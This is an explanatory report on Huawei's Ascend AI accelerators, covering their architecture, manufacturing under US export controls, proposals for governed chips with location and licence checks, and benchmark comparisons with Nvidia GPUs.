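# Huawei's Ascend accelerators: what they show about designing AI chips under sanctions instead of copying them

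## What are Ascend accelerators, and what is a governed chip?

Ascend is a line of AI accelerators made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. Accelerators are processors designed for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. In China, Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's GPUs, such as the H100. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, when the United States began to cut the company off from American technology, and has developed every later model under some form of US restrictions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, the newest Ascend has roughly half the rated arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

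### Inside the package

"Chip" can mean either a die, which is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, or a package, which is the finished device and may hold several dies. In production counts, one chip or one unit means one package.

The logic die does the arithmetic. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has, how fast they run, and whether data arrives quickly enough to keep them busy. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, supplies the data. It consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic die. The link between the two needs thousands of tiny wires, packed far too densely for a circuit board, so both sit on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon that carries only wiring. A single logic die can't grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more logic put several dies side by side. Epoch AI gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, which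 joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

Big dies are also harder to make. Defects land more or less at random across a wafer and one of them can ruin a die, so the yield (the share of dies that work) falls exponentially as the area grows. The simplest model is Y = e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an invented defect density of 0.2 per square centimetre, about 26% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with about 45% of 400 mm² dies. Those areas are Epoch AI's approximate figures for the logic dies in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 accelerators, respectively, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the shrink.

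A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name like "7 nm" or, at the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, "N+2". A newer node generally fits more transistors into the same area. The names long ago stopped matching any measurement on the chip. For example, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a recent Huawei phone processor from a "7 nm" line, in which the finest metal wiring repeated every 32.5 nm.

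### Who makes what

Designing chips, manufacturing them and making memory are separate businesses. Nvidia designs GPUs but owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips for others. It buys HBM from memory makers such as SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

Huawei works the same way. Its design arm, HiSilicon, designs Ascend as well as Huawei's phone processors, server processors and networking chips. TSMC used to manufacture HiSilicon's designs, and SMIC does now. For memory, Huawei has used South Korean HBM and, increasingly, chips from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer. Programmers use Ascend through CANN, Huawei's much less mature counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software.

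A "Chinese chip" can be Chinese in one respect and foreign in others. Epoch AI cites a teardown (opening a chip to learn who made each part) of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator of 2025. The teardown found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. A chip has an indigenous design if its architecture and circuits were designed domestically, wherever it is manufactured. Such a chip may contain no domestically made logic or memory, so a claim that Huawei is "independent" means little unless it specifies whether it refers to design, logic manufacturing or memory.

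### The Ascend line

The table counts only the dies that do arithmetic. Some packages also hold input/output dies.

| Accelerator | Year | Logic dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 2019 | 1 | 32 GB HBM |
| 910B | 2023 | 1 | 64 GB HBM |
| 910C | 2025 | 2 | 128 GB HBM |
| 950PR | 2026 (early) | 2 | 128 GB, probably not HBM |
| 950DT | 2026 (planned for the last quarter) | 2 | 144 GB HBM |

The two 950s share the same compute silicon but have different memory, because the two stages of running a language model use memory differently. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. In the second, decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and has to read its weights (the numbers set by training) repeatedly, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. The 950PR is for prefill, and its memory moves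 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT's memory moves 4 terabytes per second, and Huawei intends the chip for decode and training, according to Peddie in *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor*.

Huawei uses its own brand names for both kinds of memory, which makes them harder to identify. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic to be HBM. If so, Huawei was saving scarce HBM for the model that needs it most. The older 910C has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950PR.

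### The controls since 2019

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars firms from sending American goods and technology to a listed company without a licence. This left Huawei's supply of chips made in Taiwan largely unaffected, so in May 2020 the department widened its foreign direct product rule. Foundries anywhere in the world then needed a US licence to make Huawei's designs with American equipment, which every advanced foundry uses. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers, and the only one on TSMC's first process to use extreme ultraviolet light, the technique used to make today's most advanced chips. That business ended in late 2020, as Ahmad and Wagner recount. In October 2022 the US extended its restrictions to China as a whole, limiting sales of the fastest AI chips and of the tools for making advanced ones. Nvidia responded with versions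 slowed just enough to stay legal, and in October 2023 the department changed its thresholds to cover those and tightened the rules on tools. A December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and since January 2026 the US has considered licences for one older Nvidia chip, the H200, case by case.

### Governed chips

Export controls of this kind apply when a chip is sold. Once a smuggler gets the chip across a border, the seller has no control over it, and it works as well in Shenzhen as anywhere else. Some researchers and legislators therefore want to build some of the controls into the hardware.

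A governed chip is an accelerator with built-in features that let someone other than its owner verify or limit its location or use. The slowed Nvidia chips of 2022 don't qualify because Nvidia fixed their speed at the factory, and nobody could check or change anything after the sale. A security feature that only the owner can use doesn't count either.

Location verification is the milder of the two main examples. In the version that uses "pings", a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds puts the chip within c × t / 2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply in 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer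 than it is. However, somebody who extracts the key can leave a small device in Singapore to answer the pings while the accelerator runs in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions that the feature has some appeal for honest owners, who could prove that their chips have not been diverted, which would make compliance cheaper.

Usage limits go further, and the best-known design for them is in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware (its lowest-level software) is genuine and up to date and, where the rules require it, that the chip holds a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.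 The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licence as a digital key that expires unless renewed, so an exporter who learned that a buyer had broken the terms of sale could decline to renew it.

The same report pairs licences with a way for owners to prove what they have done, such as how much computation a training run used, without handing over their data. Among later proposals, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes a cap on how many accelerators an owner can link together, which would obstruct very large jobs but not small ones. With international agreements in mind, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a separate "guarantee processor" on the device that can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do.

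These controls have to keep working even if the chip's owner tries to remove them. CNAS found much of the needed technology already present on commercial chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, but noted that companies do not usually design it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, such as a sanctioned state. The report estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden the technology. As an intermediate step, it suggested chips that show indelible evidence of tampering, which helps only if inspectors can examine them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes replacing a single security module with thousands of small blocks spread through the chip, each of which checks for authorisation separately, so that defeating one would not be enough to bypass the control.

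No US law requires either feature on the accelerators that ship today. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. As of 4 December 2026, it was about to be added to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Even if the act becomes law, it might not produce a governed chip. Under the committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), periodic visits by auditors would be enough, and the department would have up to a year to act. Usage limits are further off. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a cosponsor of the act, intends to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to check for a licence before they can connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately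 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The closest thing to a governed chip now in force is a condition Nvidia sets for some customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing, known as "neoclouds", must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are, as Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026). The requirement applies only to these companies, and Nvidia can drop it at any time. Building a real governed chip may take little further technical work, though. Foster told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking is already built into Nvidia's chips, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

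### Four options for a sanctioned state

If governed chips became the only advanced ones on the market, a state under sanctions could buy them and accept the controls. It would immediately get the fastest hardware and mature software, but a foreign company or government could see where its chips were, or stop them working by letting a licence lapse.

The state could also buy the chips, openly or through smugglers, and tamper with them. Its engineers would only have to defeat the governing feature. A firmware flaw would let them do this on every chip running the same version, at least until a patch arrives, and under the CNAS design a chip that missed the patch would stop working. They may have to repeat a physical attack on each package. Either way, the state would still need a steady supply of chips made by others.

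A state that wanted to be free of that supply could clone a Western accelerator. It would copy the circuit design from stolen files or by reverse engineering, leave out the parts that check locations and licences, and find a foundry to manufacture the rest. It could instead design its own accelerator, which would have no foreign controls. That would take an experienced design team, several years, and a software stack that programmers are willing to learn.

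Copying a chip saves design work, and perhaps some software work if the copy can run programs written for the original. But a copy needs a foundry and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) just as much as a home-grown design does, and since 2020 American controls have mostly tried to keep both from Huawei.

A country can also follow several of these courses at once. Faisal reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huawei, meanwhile, is still building Ascends. It decided to design its own accelerators before anyone was selling governed ones, so it wasn't trying to avoid such built-in controls. Its record is therefore only indirect evidence about the choice between cloning and designing.

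How far has Huawei got in designing its own accelerators while cut off from the best foundries and memory, and how much of the result is its own work? Does that record give reason to expect that a state facing governed chips would also design its own, rather than copy a Western chip and leave out the controls?

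## Which parts of an Ascend chip are Huawei's own design?

Huawei designed the part of an Ascend chip that does the AI arithmetic. That part's architecture, Da Vinci, works quite differently from an Nvidia GPU. The chip's small general-purpose processors run Arm's instruction set, many of its external connections follow industry standards, and the manufacturing process belongs to the foundry. With the 950, Huawei added a way of writing programs that closely resembles Nvidia's.

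So whether Ascend is a copy depends on what one means by copying, which could happen at four levels:

| Level | What a copier would take | Where Ascend stands |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and layout | The transistors and wires, and their positions on the die | Very probably Huawei's own in the AI cores, but the evidence is indirect |
| Architecture | The units on the chip, their instructions, and the routes data takes between them | Huawei's own |
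| Programming model | The way a programmer divides up work and finds data | Huawei's own, plus a second one on the 950 that resembles Nvidia's |
| Manufacturing process | The recipe for printing a layout in silicon | TSMC's or SMIC's |

A clone takes the circuits and layout, and the architecture and programming model come with them. The manufacturing process doesn't.

### Inside a Da Vinci core

*DaVinci*, a presentation by Huawei's engineers (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), describes a core built around a unit called the "cube", which multiplies whole blocks of numbers. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications but only 2N² input numbers, so a chip that takes in whole blocks can use each number many times before fetching another. In each clock cycle, the cube multiplies one 16 × 16 block by another, which takes 16³ = 4,096 multiply-adds and uses every input 16 times. If a multiply-add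 counts as two operations, the 32 cores of the original 910, running at just under 1 GHz, reach the 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second that Huawei gives for the chip.

The cube only multiplies matrices. A vector unit applies one operation to a row of up to 128 numbers of 16 bits each, which suits the steps between matrix multiplications, such as activation functions. A scalar unit handles single numbers, such as loop counters and memory addresses, and passes instructions to the other units.

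The hard part is feeding the cube. By Liao and colleagues' figures, the chip's arithmetic units could consume about 2,000 times as much data per second as its HBM could deliver. Da Vinci makes up the difference with several layers of small, fast buffers, in which data waits to be used again. Suppose a program multiplies a 128 × 256 matrix A by a 256 × 128 matrix B, both in 16-bit numbers:

1. The memory transfer engine, a unit that only moves data, brings A and B from HBM into the core's 1 MB L1 buffer.
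2. It copies A into a buffer named L0A and B into another named L0B. Each holds 64 KB, which these matrices fill exactly.
3. In each cycle, the cube takes one 16 × 16 block from each buffer, multiplies them and adds the product to a running total in a third buffer, L0C. The whole job takes 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 block multiplications, so at least 1,024 cycles.
4. The result moves to the Unified Buffer, where the vector unit can apply an activation function.
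5. The transfer engine writes the result back to HBM.

The program has to specify each of these movements. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) points out that the first 910 has no hardware cache to compensate for a bad choice of block size. The transfer engine, the cube and the vector unit each have their own instruction queue, so the cube can work on one block while the next is being transferred. The program must also include signals that stop the cube from reading a buffer before the data has arrived.

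### How an Nvidia GPU differs

On an Nvidia GPU, the programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the hardware runs thousands of copies of it on different data. The threads run in lockstep groups of 32, called warps. Each of the GPU's many processors holds dozens of warps and switches to another when one is waiting for memory. Hardware caches keep recently used data close by without instructions from the program. Since 2017, Nvidia's GPUs have also had matrix units, called tensor cores, but these sit inside the same processors and run instructions issued by warps.

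The first Da Vinci core follows a single stream of instructions, each of which can start a large block of arithmetic, rather than using warps as a GPU does. Huawei's engineers argued that this saved silicon. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, adjusted to the same 12 nm process, a GPU block with a tensor core reached 1.7 trillion operations per second in 5.2 mm², and a Da Vinci core reached 8 trillion in 13.2 mm². That is nearly twice as much arithmetic per square millimetre, though the comparison is Huawei's own and covers only peak speed.

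Pairing a matrix unit with a vector unit isn't unique to Huawei. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) groups Ascend with AI processors from Qualcomm, AMD and Intel, all of which give up some of a GPU's flexibility for efficiency. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) compares the cube to the matrix unit in Google's TPU. Huawei used a known type of design, but the core has its own instruction set and isn't a rearranged GPU.

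### From the 910 to the 950

The 2019 chip's package holds eight dies: a 456 mm² compute die, a 168 mm² input/output die, four HBM stacks and two blank dies that only keep the package mechanically even.

The 910B is recognisably a revision of the 910. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared Huawei's technical documents for the two chips and found similar designs. The 910B has a higher clock speed, fewer active cores, an extra vector unit in each core, and newer memory. Huawei also split the cube and vector units into separate cores, each with its own scalar unit and code, according to its *NPU Architecture Version 220x*. These cores can run different programs at the same time, but the cube's results must be written to memory shared by the whole chip before a vector core can use them.

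Huawei made the 910C, its 2025 flagship, by putting two dies of this kind in one package, without needing a new core or a denser process. According to *AMLA* (2025), each die has 24 cube cores, 48 vector cores and 64 GB of HBM that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, so the package has twice as much of each. According to *HyperOffload* (2026), a fast link joins the dies, which share eight stacks of HBM. The cores changed little, if at all. Huawei's guide lists the same core version for both chips' product lines, and *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, treats software compiled for the 910B as able to run on the 910C.

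The 950 also has two compute dies, though smaller ones. Independent measurements support this. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) timed memory reads from every core of a 950PR. The cores fell into two groups with matching patterns of delay, one for each die. Further timing tests showed that each cube core works with two vector cores, as in the 910C.

Pan and colleagues report that the 950 keeps the 910B's basic cube operations and differs on the vector side. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, which describes a core generation that matches the 950, lists a new direct path from the cube's output buffer to the vector core's Unified Buffer, so data no longer has to detour through shared memory as it did between the 910B's separate cores. The vector cores also gained registers, so they no longer have to write every intermediate result back to the buffer. These changes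 look like the work of a team that understands its own architecture and is fixing its weak points, which is better evidence of design skill than one original chip would be.

### SIMD and SIMT

The largest addition to the vector cores is a second way to process data. Before the 950, they used only SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), in which one instruction acts on a whole row of numbers. SIMD works well when the numbers are next to each other in memory, but badly when a program needs, say, 32 entries scattered across a table of a million, because it must first collect them into a row.

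SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads") is Nvidia's approach. The programmer writes code for one entry, and each thread works out its own address and can take its own branch. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu (2025) announced in his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the 950 would combine the two approaches and cut the smallest block of memory the chip can fetch from 512 bytes to 128. With 512-byte blocks, a program that needs 128 bytes from a scattered location throws away three-quarters of what it fetches.

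Huawei followed Nvidia closely here. The table compares a 950 vector core with one of the processors in an Nvidia GPU. The Nvidia figures come from a Huawei training deck and the software company Modular. The 950 figures come from Pan and colleagues and Huawei's programming guides, including *Thread Architecture*.

| | Nvidia GPU processor | 950 vector core |
|---|---|---|
| Threads in a warp | 32 | 32 |
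| Maximum threads | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Warp schedulers | 4 | 4 |
| Registers | 256 KB | 128 KB |
| Thread blocks held at once | Several | One |
| Matrix unit | Inside the processor | In a separate cube core |

The vocabulary also matches NVIDIA's documentation for CUDA. A programmer divides a job into a "grid" of "thread blocks" and refers to them with the keywords blockDim and threadIdx. Pan and colleagues describe one of the three ways to write SIMT code for the 950 as "CUDA-like".

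None of this requires Nvidia's circuits, because a programming model defines the operations a program can use, and quite different circuits can carry them out. AMD's GPUs have the same hierarchy of grids, blocks and warps on hardware that AMD designed, usually with 64 threads to a warp, according to AMD's *HIP programming model*. Huawei added schedulers and registers to its existing vector core and turned part of the Unified Buffer into a cache for the threads. Matrix multiplication still goes through the cube, so a CUDA program that relies on tensor cores would need substantial rewriting.

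Huawei had a good reason to move closer to Nvidia. Xu promised that the change would make programming easier, and unfamiliarity is a drawback of an original design. Pan and colleagues cite tests in which language models wrote working code for Ascend on the first try at most 2.1% of the time, compared with 44% to 53% for CUDA, perhaps because their training data included so little Ascend code.

### Circuits, licensed parts and design tools

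The main evidence that Huawei designed its own circuits is the architecture. A Da Vinci core has units and connections that an Nvidia core lacks, so Huawei can't have copied the whole core's layout from Nvidia. It could still have copied something smaller, such as a memory controller. To find out, someone would have to photograph the dies layer by layer and compare them with other companies' chips. The 910C teardown identified who made the parts, but it didn't check whether their circuits were copied.

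Layout also depends on the manufacturing process, because each foundry has its own rules for the size and spacing of transistors and wires. Even with all of Nvidia's files, Huawei would have had to redraw a layout meant for TSMC before SMIC could use it.

The clearest foreign contribution is Arm's instruction set. Besides the AI cores, an Ascend chip has ordinary processor cores that schedule work and handle code with many branches. In the small Ascend 310 of 2018, Liao and colleagues label these cores A55 and M3, which are Arm designs. The 910 has TaiShan cores, which Huawei designed to run Arm's instruction set. Shan and Patel found "Linx816" cores in the 950PR, which also run Arm's 64-bit instructions. Huawei probably designed these too, since Xu uses a similar name, LinxiCore, for the company's proprietary server core. Huawei relies less on Arm when it licenses only the instruction set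 than when it licenses a core design, but it still depends on Arm's specification.

The 910 connects to host computers and networks through the industry standards PCIe and RoCE, and links accelerators to each other through Huawei's own HCCS. Any company can design its own circuits for a published standard, but many chip designers buy ready-made ones from specialist suppliers. Liao and colleagues' slides do not show who designed the 910's PCIe and RoCE circuits, so they may or may not be Huawei's. The 950 likewise supports both common number formats, such as MXFP4, and Huawei's own 8-bit format, HiF8.

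The evidence is thinnest for design software. Engineers need specialised programs to turn a description of a chip's logic into a layout of billions of transistors and check it against the foundry's rules. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence are among the main suppliers, and the May 2020 rule also covered designs that Huawei produced with controlled American software. Huawei's architecture slides and programming guides don't name the tools used for the first 910, which predates the rule, or for any later model. The company may have kept using copies it already had, obtained newer ones despite the rule, or switched to Chinese tools. Only a switch to Chinese tools would make the design process itself independent of the United States. A company cloning an Nvidia chip would need the same kind of software to redraw it for a Chinese foundry.

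## How well do the 910B and 910C perform?

On paper, a 910B has about a third of the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, and a 910C has about four-fifths. When Huawei tested how fast the 910C could serve a large language model, it reached about nine-tenths of an H100's speed. Training has gone less well, at least for one important customer outside Huawei. Nvidia also now sells much faster chips than the H100.

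### Rated speed

Manufacturers rate an accelerator by how many arithmetic operations it could do each second if all its units were always busy. A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations per second, and a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand TFLOPS. The rating is higher for numbers with fewer bits, which are less precise. Switching from 16-bit numbers (FP16) to 8-bit ones (FP8) usually doubles the speed, and switching to 4-bit numbers (FP4) at least doubles it again.

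The table gives "dense" ratings, which exclude any speedup from skipping zeros. A dash marks a figure that isn't firmly established. The B300 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's.

| Accelerator | FP16 (TFLOPS) | FP8 (TFLOPS) | FP4 (TFLOPS) | Memory | Bandwidth | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 310–380, by variant | No FP8 | No FP4 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | About 400 W |
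| 910C | About 800 | No FP8 | No FP4 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | – |
| 950PR | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | – |
| 950DT | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | – |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | No FP4 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,100–1,400 W |

The 910C's FP16 throughput is 800 TFLOPS, about 80% of the H100's 989 TFLOPS. Its memory has 96% of the H100's bandwidth and 60% more capacity. The 910C's figures come from TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025).

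Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, does worse against the H100 than its 2025 chip, the 910C. At FP8, the 950 reaches 1,000 TFLOPS, about half the H100's 1,979. The main reason is probably the 950's smaller dies. But the two chips are compared with the H100 at different precisions, because the 910C has no FP8 arithmetic. The 950 also adds FP4, which the H100 lacks. For models that tolerate 4-bit numbers, the 950 would provide 2,000 TFLOPS, about the same as the H100's best speed at FP8.

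A B300 is 6.75 times as fast as either 950 at FP4 (13,500 / 2,000). Its memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's, so its lead over the 950DT should be smaller in decode.

### Making up for weak chips with more of them

Huawei compensates for the gap by selling bigger systems. The CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 910Cs across 16 racks so they can work on one model together. Nvidia's comparable product at the time, the GB200 NVL72, joined 72 Blackwell GPUs in a single rack.

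The network makes each of these a single system. According to Epoch AI, both networks are non-blocking, meaning every chip can send data at full speed to any other, even when all of them are sending at once. Each 910C can send about 400 gigabytes per second and each Blackwell GPU about 900. Nvidia connects its GPUs with copper cables, which are cheap and reliable but carry such fast signals only a metre or two. Huawei's sixteen racks don't fit within that distance, so it uses copper inside each rack and optical fibre between racks. Every fibre needs a transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back, and the system has almost 7,000 transceivers.

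The research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's NVL72 in April 2025. It put the CloudMatrix at about 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision and the NVL72 at 180. Huawei's system had 1.7 times the arithmetic speed with 5.3 times as many chips. It drew about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the NVL72, so it used roughly 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Each 910C accounted for almost 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the networking and host processors. An operator with plenty of electricity and no legal way to buy Blackwell might well accept the higher power use.

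More than 1,000 of the 910C systems are in use, according to *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a Huawei announcement carried by the Chinese business site Caijing.

### Serving DeepSeek-R1

The best public measurements of the 910C are in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a 2025 paper by Zuo and colleagues at Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the CloudMatrix384's 384 chips. R1 has 671 billion parameters and is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends each token (a piece of text) to only a few of its many small sub-networks, or "experts".

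The researchers used six groups of 16 chips for prefill and the other 160 chips for decode. Each of the 320 dies in the decode chips held one expert from each layer. A die therefore had few weights to read from memory, but tokens had to travel across the network to the right experts and back at every layer. Splitting a model this finely only helps if the network is fast. They also rounded numbers to 8-bit integers, which the 910C can process at about twice its FP16 speed.

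For comparison, they used published results for the same model on H100s running SGLang, an open-source serving program:

| | 910C | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, tokens per second per chip | 6,688 | 7,417 |
| Decode, tokens per second per chip | 1,943 | 2,172 |
| Time between output tokens in the decode test | 49 ms | About 55 ms |
| Prefill, tokens per second per rated TFLOPS | 4.45 | 3.75 |
| Decode, tokens per second per rated TFLOPS | 1.29 | 1.10 |

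Per chip, the 910C reached about 90% of the H100's throughput in both stages. Its rated 8-bit speed is about 76% of the H100's, so it comes out ahead in the last two rows. Both prefill figures assume that work spreads perfectly evenly among the experts. Without that assumption, both fall by about 15%, and the ratio between them stays the same.

A gap of 49 milliseconds between tokens gives each user about 20 tokens per second. When the team cut the gap to 15 milliseconds, decode throughput fell to 538 tokens per second per chip because each chip could serve fewer users at once.

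I think these results show what a 910C can do when Huawei's engineers tune the software for one model. The H100 figures came from other people's software, and software can matter more than the chip. In an example from Epoch AI, a newer Nvidia rack running at about 35 tokens per second per user produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU with one serving program and 9,228 with another. A 10% difference between the 910C and the H100 is very small by comparison, and a customer with less expertise might see a much larger gap.

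### Why 8,192 chips are harder than 384

In September 2025, Huawei announced two much bigger systems of this kind, which it calls "SuperPoDs". The Atlas 950 would have 8,192 chips and the Atlas 960 would have 15,488.

A non-blocking network gets expensive quickly at this scale. If every chip exchanges data with a partner in the other half of the system, the links between the halves of the CloudMatrix 384 must carry 192 × 0.4 = 77 terabytes per second in each direction. With 8,192 chips, each sending 1 terabyte per second, those links would have to carry 4,096 × 1 = 4,096 terabytes per second. That is 53 times as much traffic for 21 times as many chips, and it requires extra layers of switches, which add transceivers, power use and failures.

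Huawei can't build a non-blocking network that large, according to Epoch AI, so it connects the chips in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and 8 groups joined by another layer of switches. Nearby chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip goes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei's figure of about 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and data may reach the far side of the system much more slowly. A buyer would need to know the bandwidth between the two halves of the system, which Huawei hasn't published.

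Software can hide some of this by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. The design is fairly well suited to serving mixture-of-experts models because the messages are small. It would perform badly on a job in which every chip has to exchange a lot of data with every other.

The systems Huawei has shown so far are smaller than its 2025 plan called for. In July 2026, it exhibited an Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips, rated at 1 exaFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS) at FP8 (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). That is one of the eight groups in the full 8,192-chip design, which was due in the last quarter of 2026. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, also gave 1,024 chips as the maximum for the 950 generation.

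For the next generation, Huawei (2026) launched the Atlas 960E, which has up to 4,096 chips. Huawei calls it the largest SuperPoD in the industry, which suggests that no 8,192-chip system was already running. The larger design may still be coming. Four days after the launch, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) still described Atlas clusters of 15,488 chips.

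The 960E also deals with part of the power problem. Ordinary transceivers plug into the edge of a circuit board, so electrical signals have to cross the board to reach them. Huawei's new ones use near-packaged optics, which means they sit within a few centimetres of the chip. By Huawei's figures, 5,500 of them do the work of 48,000 ordinary transceivers and save more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as a CloudMatrix 384 uses. 王 (2026), in *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布*, explains that technicians can still replace a failed unit on its own. They usually can't do that when the optics are in the same package as the switch chip.

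### Outside tests of the 950PR

Shan and Patel, among the few people outside China to have had a 950PR to test, worked out the layout of its dies in October 2026 and measured how long it takes to fetch data. In their program, each read gave the address of the next, so the chip couldn't save time by fetching several at once. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies of the program running and 182 with 56, then jumped to 391 with 64. Their unit had 28 cube cores and therefore 56 vector cores, so the last eight of the 64 copies had to wait for a second round.

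In these measurements, reads slow down by about a third when every vector core is busy. That is useful to programmers writing for the chip, but it doesn't measure how fast the chip runs a model. The chip's own monitor showed it drawing 203 watts while idle, more than a quarter of the H100's maximum power draw.

Shan and Patel also found many variants of the 950 with different core counts, memory capacities and cache sizes, though some may exist only for testing. They think this is because only some dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei grades both and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory, whereas Nvidia grades only the compute dies. A customer who buys a chip sold as a 950PR may therefore get less than the rated speed.

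Huawei claims that the 950PR has about 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20 (Uko, 2026, *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*). The H20, one of the chips Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, is rated at 296 TFLOPS at FP8. The 950PR's rating is 3.4 times that, so the claim is plausible for prefill. I doubt that it holds for decode, because the H20 has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the 950PR has 1.6 TB/s.

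### Training

Training is a harder test than serving because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and one failure can stop them all. The usual measure of efficiency is model FLOPs utilisation, which is the arithmetic the model strictly needs divided by the arithmetic the chips could have done in the same time at their rated speed.

Huawei has trained its own large models, called Pangu, on Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes one with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips, with utilisation above 50%. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this run needed 6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations. At a 910B's rated speed and 50% utilisation, 8,192 chips would need about three months. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s, so Huawei's figure is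 good, though the models and set-ups differ.

Pangu Ultra is a dense model, which means it uses every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because the chips spend more time exchanging data. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei reported 30% utilisation when training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab behind R1, had a much worse experience. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept trying to use Ascend for inference. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips had stability problems, slow connections between chips and weak software.

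That story relies on unnamed sources, but it fits with the Pangu results. Huawei controlled both the Pangu model and the hardware, so its engineers could change either to suit the other. DeepSeek had developed its own model and methods on Nvidia GPUs. High utilisation in a finished run also doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed.

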